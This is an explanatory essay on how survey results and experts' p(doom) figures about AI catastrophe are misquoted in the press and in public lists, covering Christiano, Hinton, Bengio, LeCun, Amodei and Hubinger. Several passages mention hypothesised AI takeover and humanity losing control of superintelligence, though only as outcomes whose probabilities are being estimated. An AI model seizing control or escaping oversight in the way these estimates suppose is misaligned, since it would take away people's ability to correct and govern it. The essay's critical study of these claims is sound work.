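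The 36% is the share of respondents who agreed with a statement, and none of them gave a probability. One researcher might well call a 1% chance plausible, while another might reserve the word for 20% or more. The figure also includes people who chose "weakly agree", which the instructions told them to do if they leaned even slightly that way.

The survey was small. Michael and colleagues counted answers from 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field, about 5% of everyone who had. At most 118 of them agreed with the statement. The team advertised the survey openly, and 37% of respondents found it through Twitter. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's main professional association.

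The result reached most of the press through Stanford University's annual AI Index, which repeated it the following spring. Bove (2023), in *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’*, an article for *Fortune*, attributed the finding to "a new Stanford report" and to "a third of researchers". Bove kept the most important qualifier, "could". But researchers at New York University and two other universities had run the survey in May and June 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. A reader in April 2023 would have thought researchers were reacting to the latest chatbots.

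Fox News was more precise, and told readers that the 36% came from the NLP community and that participants had been agreeing or disagreeing with statements. Other versions changed more:

- Gizmodo's *A bunch of AI researchers* described "AI researchers all over the world" who were "concerned" about such a disaster.
- A commentary on Improve the News argued for a pause in AI development because "one-third of researchers are warning" of a major catastrophe. Someone who ticks "weakly agree" on a form has not warned anybody.
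- Electronic Specifier's *36% of researchers fear nuclear-level AI catastrophe* passed on a claim from the company Atlas VPN that over a third of "credible AI experts" believe AI *will* cause one. IT-Online, a South African news site, printed nearly the same sentence.

The last of these is the worst error in any of the reports on this survey. It changes "It is plausible that AI could" to "AI will", which turns a possibility into a prediction. Sundin made the same change to the claim about half of AI researchers.

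The Jerusalem Post misread the survey's comparison with nuclear war as a prediction about nuclear weapons or energy. It asked how AI could lead to "a nuclear catastrophe", noted that the survey did not really explain this, and pointed instead to uses of AI in nuclear science. It also reported that 73% think AI "is leading to" revolutionary changes in society, when those respondents had agreed only that automation could plausibly cause such changes this century. The second error does not concern danger, so the newspaper seems to have been careless with qualifications in general.

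Some of the simplification began in the paper. "Nuclear-level catastrophe" comes from a short label that Michael and colleagues gave the statement, and respondents never saw that label. It is vaguer than "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" and could suggest an accident at a power station. Like Gizmodo, the paper also goes from describing what respondents found plausible to describing what they were concerned about.

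Michael and colleagues nevertheless think 36% may understate serious concern. Several respondents complained that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because people choose the data, the design and the uses. A researcher whose main fear was a terrorist using a chatbot could also reasonably have disagreed with the survey statement, because the terrorist would be making the decision.

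### A million deaths or a hundred billion dollars

In the largest recent study of this kind, most of the confusion was about what counts as a catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI, ranging from discrimination to weapons (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They ran three rounds from September to November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

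For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, *or* more than $100 billion in financial losses, *or* damage on a similar scale to things like democracy or privacy. If governments and companies took no new steps, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With cheap and practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10%.

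| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The financial threshold of $100 billion is much easier to reach than the threshold of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. If the experts added up losses over the five years, AI fraud that cost $21 billion a year would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. Treating the two thresholds as equally bad also values a life at $100,000. The researchers admit that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and give the example of permanent authoritarian rule, which might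 be closer in severity to a hundred million deaths than to one million.

Nobody can tell from the answers how much of the 21.5% was for deaths. False information ranked fifth by severity, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, and it is easier to imagine false information wrecking an election than killing a million people. For comparison, Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030. The difference in definition must explain some of the gap, but it can't explain all of it because the forecasters were also different people.

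Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened by putting the odds at one in five that AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do "mass harm that could kill millions". It mentioned money only a few lines later, in an accurate summary of the definition. Readers who stopped after the first sentence would have thought the experts were talking about mass death. The AI news site AInauten then dropped "could" from its summary of the article and wrote of "mass harm killing millions".

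The same sentence in Axios also understates the chance that AI will gain dangerous capabilities. The 21.5% was the chance that such capabilities would cause a catastrophe, not that AI would gain them. AI can't do harm with capabilities it doesn't have, so the chance of its gaining them must be at least as high, and is probably much higher.

International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), which cited Axios, took this further. Its headline continues "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities", which turns an average probability of about 20% into a fifth of the scientists and leaves out the catastrophe. An average of 21.5% could mean that every expert said 21.5%. The headline makes the experts look far less worried than they were, because it implies that four in five doubt AI could ever become dangerous. But the article's first sentence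 enlarges the risk, because it mentions a million deaths and leaves out the money. The subheading between the headline and that sentence gives all three parts of the definition.

In Ukraine, InternetUA's *Як розвиток технологій може вбити людство* ("How the development of technology could kill humanity", 2026) put the chance of an "AI apocalypse" at 10%, or more than 20% without regulation. The deadliest part of the study's definition is a million deaths, about one in 8,000 people worldwide, which is far short of an apocalypse. The article does explain the definition correctly later on.

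Three days before its article on the five risks, Axios also used the study in a piece about biological weapons. That piece kept the "or" between deaths and damage and distinguished the figures with and without precautions. But it introduced them with "The experts aren't hedging", although the uncertainty range around the 21.5% runs from about 17% to 26% and the researchers list several reasons for caution. It also gave a 12% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and "another 12%" from weapons, which makes it sound as if the two add up to 24%. The categories overlap, and Saeri and colleagues mention that an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in both.

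The business site CFO Dive made the opposite mistake. It kept the whole definition but wrote that "rogue or weaponized" AI has 10% odds of causing such harm. The two risks that best fit that description had estimated odds of about 21% without new precautions and 12% with them. The 10% was a threshold the researchers used to compare all 24 risks.

The universities' own publicity had simplified the results before any of these outlets did. University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) merged the separate risks into "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI". That is true but odd, since a single risk was already at 21.5% and the chance of a catastrophe from any of them can't be lower. If the 18 risks were separate and independent, and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

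1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85, or 85%.

The risks are neither separate nor independent, so that figure is also invalid. The experts did not estimate the overall chance, and the American press release, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), warns against combining the risks into one number.

Another article from MIT Sloan loosened the definition to harms that include "the potential for" more than a million deaths, and International Business Times copied the phrase. The study's definition requires the deaths to happen, but the looser wording might also cover an averted disaster that killed nobody.

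All of these reports, including the accurate ones, rely on a panel that may be more worried than other experts, especially about their own subjects, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The panelists specialized in the risks of AI, and some had put themselves forward. Each rated only the risks they knew best, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. "Experts on AI risk" would therefore describe the panel better than International Business Times' "scientists".

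### A forecast of other people's opinions

Researchers, like journalists, can misdescribe survey questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the experiment with "1 in X" estimates, also surveys a panel of AI experts. Its summary of one round reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The rapid scenario included AI that writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The average expert gave a "slow" scenario 28%.

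Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, then estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Their answers are forecasts of how other experts will vote, not estimates of how likely each scenario is.

A scenario can be the best match without coming true in full. If AI were outcompeting every software engineer in 2030 but hadn't cured anything, many panellists might still choose "rapid" as the closest of the three scenarios. The chance that everything in the "rapid" description happens should therefore be lower than the chance that "rapid" is the best match. Reporting the 23% without explaining that it refers to the best match makes dramatic progress look more likely than the experts said.

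Second, a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose one panellist thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so clearly rapid that everyone votes for it, and that otherwise no one will. Another is certain that progress will fall between moderate and rapid, and expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Both should answer 23%, although the second sees no chance of the full rapid scenario. This problem could push the figure up or down, and we can't tell by how much from the published average.

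After a critic pointed out the missing qualification, Connacher Murphy of the institute agreed that the figure should not appear without the words "best matching" and promised to revise the report. Benjamin Tereick, who doesn't work there, thought the original wording was only slightly inaccurate. His view is fair if the panel's votes are nearly unanimous and the scenario comes true roughly as written, but nobody can assume either in advance. The question was hard to understand, and one of the forecasters who had answered it later misdescribed it too.

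The panel's figure is about the speed of progress, not catastrophe. People who expect AI to become dangerous soon could cite the 23% and people who expect little change could cite the 28%, both relying on the same misdescription.

### The 95% of AI projects that failed

In August 2025 journalists wrote that, according to a report from a group at MIT, 95% of companies' generative AI pilot projects were failing. The claim contributed to a fall in technology shares and became popular with people who think AI is overrated.

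In a podcast episode recorded in February 2026, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that encourages people to work on AI risk, went back to the report. It had asked organizations about AI tools made for a specific task. Of all those in the study, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organizations that never tried. Among those that did, the success rate was

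5 ÷ 20 = 0.25, or 25%.

Wiblin compares the claim to saying that 95% of Tinder users have failing marriages, when most of them haven't been on a date. The mistake first appeared in the report's description of its own chart, and the press repeated it.

To count as a success, a project also had to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, so one that broke even counted as a failure. The 5% seems to come from 52 interviews, which would make it two or three companies. *Fortune*, whose article made the claim famous, reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but the report describes 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. As with the "over 700" academics in *The New York Times*, the larger numbers made a weak result look reliable. Most journalists couldn't have checked, because the full report wasn't publicly available when the story spread.

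The team behind the report was developing AI agents or software for them, and the report recommended that kind of technology as the remedy for the failures. Wiblin doesn't accuse them of dishonesty, but people who sell AI can benefit from a statistic that makes other people's AI look bad.

Wiblin's correction also introduces an error. In the episode he says that staff at over 90% of the companies regularly used tools such as ChatGPT for work. The written summary changes this to over 90% of *staff*, and Wiblin soon refers to "almost all workers". A company where ten out of a hundred employees regularly use a chatbot would count towards the first figure, but more than ninety would have to use one to match the second. This time the error makes AI look more useful. Wiblin also says that the real finding points in "roughly the opposite direction" from the headline, which is too strong, since three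 quarters of the organizations that ran pilots still had no success by the report's standard.

### Which way do the errors lean?

The press tended to drop details in these cases, which exaggerated the danger of AI in some reports and understated it in others. Writers who changed the outcome usually made it worse, reporting extinction or disempowerment as extinction alone, and deaths or financial losses as deaths alone. Changes to the number more often made it smaller. Semafor, IFLScience, Gizmodo and CFO Dive all reported figures that were too low for the questions they described.

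Ordinary shortening could explain most of this. "At least" is easy to cut, and cutting it always makes a result look lower. A list of harms joined by "or" is too long for a headline, and a writer with room for only one will choose a million deaths over $100 billion. A reporter with no opinion about AI could make both changes in the same sentence.

Shortening doesn't explain why Atlas VPN replaced "could" with "will", or why InternetUA wrote of an "apocalypse", but both changes make the story more exciting. The 95% claim was also exciting and spread at least as well as the frightening figures, so a number can appeal to editors without making AI seem alarmingly powerful.

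These examples can't show which kind of error is more common, because critics tend to collect reports that are wrong. To find out, someone would have to take a random sample of the articles about one survey and compare each with the survey itself. The sample would also include accurate reports like IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, which gave the Delphi study's whole definition of catastrophe in its second sentence.

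## Where do well-known people's figures come from, and how are they misquoted?

Readers can check a claim about a survey against its published questions, but a well-known person's p(doom) is harder to check. It often began as an unprepared answer on a podcast or on television, and later writers tend to copy it from each other or from a list. In most of the cases below, they copied the number correctly but changed what it was the probability of.

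### Paul Christiano's 50%

Paul Christiano led work at OpenAI on making language models do what people want, and left in 2021. In April 2023 he told the podcast Bankless that there was maybe "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Fortune (2023) also quoted his estimate, from the same interview, of a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead.

On 27 April Christiano posted a fuller account online, largely because people had misread numbers he had given on a podcast. By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. His main estimates were:

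| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of someone building powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity has "irreversibly messed up" its future within the same ten years | 46% |

Christiano's 46% is the sum of 22% for a takeover, 9% for most people dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia. His 20% for mass death includes the same 9%, plus 11% for a takeover that kills most people. The other 26 percentage points of his "doom" figure cover outcomes in which at least half of humanity is still alive after ten years.

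In *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'* (*The Independent*, 3 May 2023), Cuthbertson explained the 50% as a significant chance that AI would lead to "the destruction of humanity". He left out Christiano's estimate of 10 to 20%, the one that mentioned people dying. Readers would have thought Christiano's figure for that danger was at least two and a half times as high as it was. Cuthbertson also called him one of the creators of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released the year after Christiano left. Business Insider published *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023) the same day, also with the 50% figure and an undefined "doom" in the headline.

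Christiano's 20% has also been misdescribed. He meant the chance that more than half of humanity dies, but a note to Wikipedia's table of p(doom) figures describes it as the chance of "human extinction". He is partly responsible, since he called the 9% an "additional extinction probability" in his own post, a phrase he later admitted was imprecise.

He also warned readers not to take the numbers too exactly. He wrote that they had about half a significant figure, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. He did not recommend that anyone defer to them.

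When Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he described the danger without giving a percentage. According to Axios, he wrote that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if people build it without better alignment, and that "most people could die" if that happens. Readers can learn both the condition and the outcome from this statement, but not from the 50% headlines.

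### Hinton's two numbers

In 2023 an interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton to estimate the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He laughed and said it was between "naught percent and 100 percent", according to the transcript in the forum post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*.

In June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton told an audience that he thought the existential risk from AI was more than 50%, but that he didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. He put an estimate that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" at about 10 to 20%.

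There is nothing inconsistent about this. People who make forecasts often distinguish what their own reasoning suggests from what they conclude after allowing for the chance that others know better. Suppose that Hinton's own figure is 50% and that the people he respects give 5% on average. He would arrive at about 15% if he gave his own view a weight of 22% and theirs 78%:

0.22 × 50% + 0.78 × 5% ≈ 15%.

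The 10 to 20% figure is the better guide to what Hinton concludes, but the figure above 50% is better for averaging the opinions of many experts. The lower figure already includes other people's opinions, so averaging it with theirs would count them twice.

Writers usually quote only one of Hinton's two figures. If Anyone Builds It accurately presents "more than 50 percent" as one of his "personal estimates", but omits the 10 to 20% he prefers to give in public. News reports nearly always give only the 10 to 20%, so he seems less worried than his own reasoning makes him.

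Some misquotes change the outcome that a figure refers to. In a 2025 television interview, Hinton gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI systems "will take over" and called it a "wild guess", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. A takeover would not necessarily kill everyone, but most reports describe his figure as the chance of extinction.

The deadline varies even more. Fortune (2026) gives Hinton's figure as 10 to 20% "within just three decades". *Are we creating alien beings?*, dig.watch's summary of a conference session, gives it as 20% within 20 years, and for "catastrophic harm" instead of extinction. Hinton named no deadline in the 2024 and 2025 answers above, though he may have on other occasions.

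### "Just a sort of gut feeling"

On 12 August 2026 the CNN anchor Phil Mattingly reminded Hinton of his "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe out humanity, and asked whether anything had changed his mind. According to the transcript of CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2026), Hinton first replied that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", because the technology is too new for there to be good evidence. He did not give a new number, but said that the idea of building AI systems that care about people more than about themselves had made him a little less scared.

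Four weeks later Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, wrote that Hinton had "more recently" put the number at 10 to 20%, and linked to the CNN interview. But Mattingly, not Hinton, had mentioned the number in that interview. Scribner quoted Hinton's remark about a wild guess in the next line, so readers did get his warning, but they would still have thought that Hinton had recently repeated his estimate.

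In September Hinton gave the BBC the interview in which he called 10% "not unreasonable". *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that in the interview Hinton thought it would be foolish to say only 1%. It also reports that he once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, later thought it was 10 to 20, and now thinks it is perhaps ten or less. The headline calls a 10% chance of wiping out humanity no exaggeration and omits his doubt about the number.

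A writer who repeats Hinton's old percentage misses the change in his timing. A 10% risk over 30 years would be about 0.35% a year, while the same risk over ten years would be about 1% a year, three times as high. Hinton has not explained how his percentage relates to his timing, so nobody can calculate how much his own estimate has changed.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that same month that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science". Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Hinton replied in *The Guardian* that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Hinton had himself acknowledged the lack of evidence in the CNN interview, so the two men disagree about how seriously to take an informed guess.

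### Bad outcomes that became extinction

Kevin Roose's *New York Times* article of December 2023 put Dario Amodei's P(doom) at 10 to 25%. Fortune's 2026 article quotes his later answer to Axios, a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", but explains "the future" in brackets as "i.e., our existence". With that addition, readers will almost inevitably think Amodei meant extinction. But extinction is just one way for things to go really badly, so his answer implies only that he should put its probability at no more than 25%.

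Axios quoted Amodei correctly in September 2026, but presented his answer as an example of other prominent people sharing a colleague's view about the risk of human extinction. That context changed the meaning of his answer in the same way that Fortune's bracketed edit had. Scribner was more careful the same day and wrote of "a catastrophic outcome".

Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of AI killing everybody at 20%, but Wikipedia's table gives only his "70–80%", from a 2025 video, and does not define the outcome. Only three people rank above him on PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*. If the list counted only outcomes in which everyone dies, he would rank much lower, near Amodei and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

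Kokotajlo has added to the confusion himself. In a 2023 statement reproduced in *If Anyone Builds It*, he put "AI doom" at 70% and called people who put it below about 20% "very unreasonable". If readers took "AI doom" to mean the death of everyone, his own later estimate would seem close to that 20% threshold.

### Bengio's calculation

Bengio, who shared the Turing Award (the highest honour in computer science) with Hinton and Yann LeCun, has explained how he reached his number, which is unusual. In July 2023 he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he "got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". The ABC reported that he started from several estimates and named two of them: a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that AI systems, or people using them, would then turn the technology against humanity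 on a large scale.

Those two numbers do not give 20%. If the second were exactly 50%, the result would be

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25%,

and since it was higher than 50%, the result should be higher too. Bengio must have rounded down or included something else, such as the chance that an attack on humanity would fail. To get from 25% to 20%, he would need to give the attack an 80% chance of succeeding, or less if his second number was well above 50%.

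The calculation is still the most useful part of his answer, because other people can update it. Someone who now thinks AI is 90% likely to reach human level within the decade, but agrees with Bengio about everything else, would raise the 20% to 36% (20% × 0.9 ÷ 0.5). Readers can't do this with lists that give only the 20%, and those lists also omit the ten-year limit on the first estimate.

### An asteroid and a nuclear war

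Wikipedia's table lists LeCun, who thinks the danger is very small, at "<0.01%". He actually said that AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid is, a comparison the table gives in a footnote.

Turning that into a percentage requires deciding how likely an asteroid strike is, and over what period. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, so the chance of a strike that size in the next century is about one in a million, or 0.0001%. On that reading, LeCun's estimate is at least a hundred times lower than the limit in the table. The table makes him look more worried than he is and wrongly implies that he worked out a number.

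LeCun's more recent comparison is much weaker. Scribner quotes him as saying that any estimate is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Somebody who puts the chance of nuclear holocaust this century at 5% could reasonably take "a lot less" to mean 0.5%, which is fifty times the table's limit of 0.01%. LeCun may not have changed his mind, since anything less likely than an asteroid strike is also much less likely than a nuclear war. But a reader who knew only the second comparison would not arrive at the table's figure.

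### The trouble with lists

In late 2026 Wikipedia's table of P(doom) figures listed 39 people. Nine entries had no date, and some of the dates were wrong. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was listed at about 5 to 50% with the date 23 May 2025, which is when an editor looked up the page. Legg gave that answer in an interview on LessWrong in May 2011, more than eleven years before ChatGPT. The investor Marc Andreessen's 0% was dated June 2024, but it came from an article *The New Yorker* published that March.

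People change their estimates, so putting the wrong date on a quoted figure can be a serious error. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80% and had been about 20% two years earlier.

The ranges in the table can also mislead, because the same range can mean different things. Legg and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, are both listed at 5 to 50%. Legg was unsure about one outcome, human extinction within about a year of human-level AI, and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. Aaronson's answer depends on what counts as doom. Jan Leike of Anthropic and Holden Karnofsky, the former head of a large philanthropic foundation, are both listed at 10 to 90%. Leike gave that range for his own estimate, but Karnofsky was commenting on other people's views when he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone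 who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, assuming that someone developed very powerful AI soon.

At the top of the table, small differences between percentages mean large differences in the chance of avoiding doom. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has an entry of 99.9% to 99.999999%, while Scribner gives him 99.99%. The lowest of these figures leaves humanity one chance in 1,000, and the highest leaves it one in 100 million. Hinton overstated Yudkowsky's figure when he put it at 99.999%. If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky's book, corrects Hinton and calls that much confidence "insane". Wikipedia lists Yudkowsky at above 95%, which leaves up to one chance in 20, compared with one in 100,000 at Hinton's figure.

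Few entries have a time frame, and those that do have it in a footnote. Yampolskiy's estimate covers the next hundred years, while Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's covers the next ten. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave his 50% for "an undefined time period". The 50% listed for Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, is conditional on somebody creating superintelligence. A reader who scans the column of percentages will compare these estimates directly.

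PauseAI warns readers about this at the top of its page, but ranking the figures still encourages readers to compare them. The list also includes other dangers, such as a gunshot wound to the chest, a year of weekly BASE jumps and a shark attack. Just below Amodei's figure is one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, which has a one in six (about 17%) chance of killing the player. That 17% is calculated from the number of chambers in the gun and refers to one person's death, while Amodei's figure is a guess about an outcome he did not define.

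Drafts of PauseAI's page included notes that the published page lacks. In one draft, PauseAI explained that Christiano's 50% applied once AI reached human level. In another, it explained that the figure for Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, "specifically means AI takeover". These short notes did more to make the numbers comparable than the general warning at the top.

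The published page also keeps old job titles, for instance listing LeCun at Meta. The French edition, Pause IA's *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, is presented as a ranking of scientists, but it includes a popular blogger, a co-founder of the video site Twitch and the founder of PauseAI.

If Anyone Builds It gives dates and exact words for the experts it quotes, which makes it more reliable than either list on those points, but it still mixes estimates of different outcomes. When an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind how likely she herself was to die from AI before 2100, she answered "like 20 percent or something." She could die in a disaster that most people survive, so her answer is not an estimate of human extinction.

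### The people who give no number

A list of p(doom) figures can include only people willing to give one. Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune in August 2026 that the chance of extinction was "not zero" and that saying anything more would be guessing. Wikipedia's editors record similar answers from Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as ">0%", which could mean 0.001% or 99%.

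Interviewers also influence the selection. Four of Wikipedia's 39 entries come from one podcast, *Doom Debates*, whose host asks guests for their p(doom). People who agree to appear have usually thought about the subject, and many of them are worried.

Thirteen of the 39 people in the table have a figure of 50% or more, not counting Hinton's private estimate. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, only 9% of respondents gave a probability that high to an "extremely bad" outcome. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but the table is still not a reliable sample of expert opinion. Some of the people in it, including two technology journalists and a live streamer, are not experts on AI.

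### What a usable list would record

*Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, on the website of Simon Fraser University in Canada, is better in some ways. It shows ranges where people gave ranges, and groups people by how far they think anyone can control AI from outside. It also marks those who build or fund AI systems, since they have a financial interest in what the public believes. By the same standard, it would also mark people whose books or campaigns depend on the danger.

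A usable list would begin with the speaker's exact words and the question they were answering. It would give the date of the statement, and allow one person several entries:

| Speaker and date | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, April 2023 | 46% | Future irreversibly damaged | Ten years after powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI |
| Christiano, April 2023 | 20% | More than half of humanity dies | Ten years after powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI |
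| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | None given |
| Legg, May 2011 | 5 to 50% | Human extinction | About a year after human-level AI | Someone builds human-level AI |

The gaps in Amodei's row are useful because they show that nobody can compare his 25% with the other figures. Where a speaker offered only a comparison, as LeCun did, the list should give the comparison and leave the number blank. For Hinton, it should include both of his 2024 figures and note which one allows for other people's opinions.

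The list should also record what the speaker expects people to do about the danger. Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, puts his p(doom) at 40%, and PauseAI notes that the other 60% consists largely of "we can pause". Christiano put the chance that AI systems built by humans take over at 15%, assuming people try to prevent it, and at about 50% if nobody tries.

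## What happened to one researcher's figure in September 2026?

Many of the figures on the public lists began as answers to an interviewer and lack a deadline or a definition of doom. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave both in September 2026 when he posted on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Within two days, writers had between them changed the number, the deadline, the outcome and the name of the person who gave the estimate.

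### Two posts on a Tuesday evening

Hubinger was answering Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old colleague who had just resigned. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge quantities of text. *I Agree With Jacob*, a post by the blogger paddo (2026), dates Coxon's seven-post announcement to the evening of 8 September, Pacific time. Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". He also wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability.

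Hubinger replied about 83 minutes later, judging by the times encoded in the two posts' ID numbers. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also said the company was doing what it could but did not yet have "a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to make such a system act as people intend.

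Hubinger used "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone, but "I personally" for the 10% figure. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, agreed that night that others shared the belief. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Marks wrote that AI developers think their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly "in the next few years", and that senior staff are generally the most worried. He gave no percentage.

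Hubinger also wrote on X that "the risk from present models is low". He was worried about AI using its abilities to build smarter versions of itself, which he said "is happening faster than we thought". Sky News quoted these remarks in a report that the British radio station Gaydio republished, but anyone who saw only the post with the number, or a screenshot of it, would not have seen them.

Coxon's first post, which gave a warning but no number, had over 150 million views by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026). Hubinger's post, which gave the number, had passed 10 million when the Bahraini news site GDN Online reported on it. Far more people saw Coxon's post than Hubinger's, so the headlines about the number mattered a good deal.

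### The number and the condition

The BBC's coverage was among the most complete. Its opening lines, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reproduced, put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, presented this as Hubinger's own opinion, and then mentioned that the present risk was low. Sky News did the same, as did Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’*, with one exception. A sentence in the Outlook India article put the chance of "AI killing humans" above 10%, which could describe a single fatal accident because it leaves out the word "all".

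The BBC's headline shares a flaw with many others, including CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Read literally, a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone is a 10% chance that AI will become capable of it. Hubinger almost certainly meant a 10% chance that it happens. The chance that AI becomes capable of killing everyone must be at least as high as the chance that it does so, which means a literal reader would underestimate his worry. The headline writers did quote him faithfully, though, and his own "it" is ambiguous.

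*Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), an article on the San Francisco site SFist, reproduced Hubinger's whole post and reported that he considers current risks low. But the headline omits "over", so it presents his minimum as his estimate, which could be 11% or 40%.

Maxwell also gave the 10% as the chance "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not stated. If Hubinger meant an overall probability, it already allows for the safeguards he expects people to build. Readers of Maxwell's version would think that the risk is below 10% once safeguards are counted, and that engineers know what proper safeguards would be. But Hubinger had just written that nobody at Anthropic had a plan for the most important ones.

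Axios reduced the figure the most. Scribner wrote that "AI researchers" had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. "Non-zero" would include a chance of one in a billion. The phrase fits an earlier statement by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, much better. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone* reports that Clark used those words in a lecture at Oxford in May.

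Comparing an estimate with other people's figures can also make it look smaller. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quoted Hubinger accurately for *Fortune* and then described the 10% median from AI Impacts' 2022 survey as close to his number. The percentages are close, but the survey question counted disempowerment as well as extinction and had no deadline, whereas Hubinger was talking about everyone dying within ten years.

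### "The next decade" and "this decade"

Writers kept confusing Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's. Coxon's was the end of "this decade", which is 2029 or 2030 depending on how one counts, while Hubinger's was the end of "the next decade", which in September 2026 meant September 2036.

Axios opened its first report with three researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", then quoted Hubinger's "next decade" a few lines later. The earlier deadline is accurate for Coxon and probably for Marks, but not for Hubinger. On 17 September, Brown (2026) reported for Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that people in the industry were saying AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade". This summary gives no percentage, so it fairly represents what Coxon wrote.

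The mistake is worse when a writer attaches the earlier deadline to the number. In Pakistan, the subheading of The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) put the risk at over 10% "within the decade", although the article's first sentence reads "the next decade". The blogger paddo also got the deadline right in the article but wrote "over 10% this decade" in the summary. Shendruk made the same error by writing "by 2030" in an essay urging people not to trust the number.

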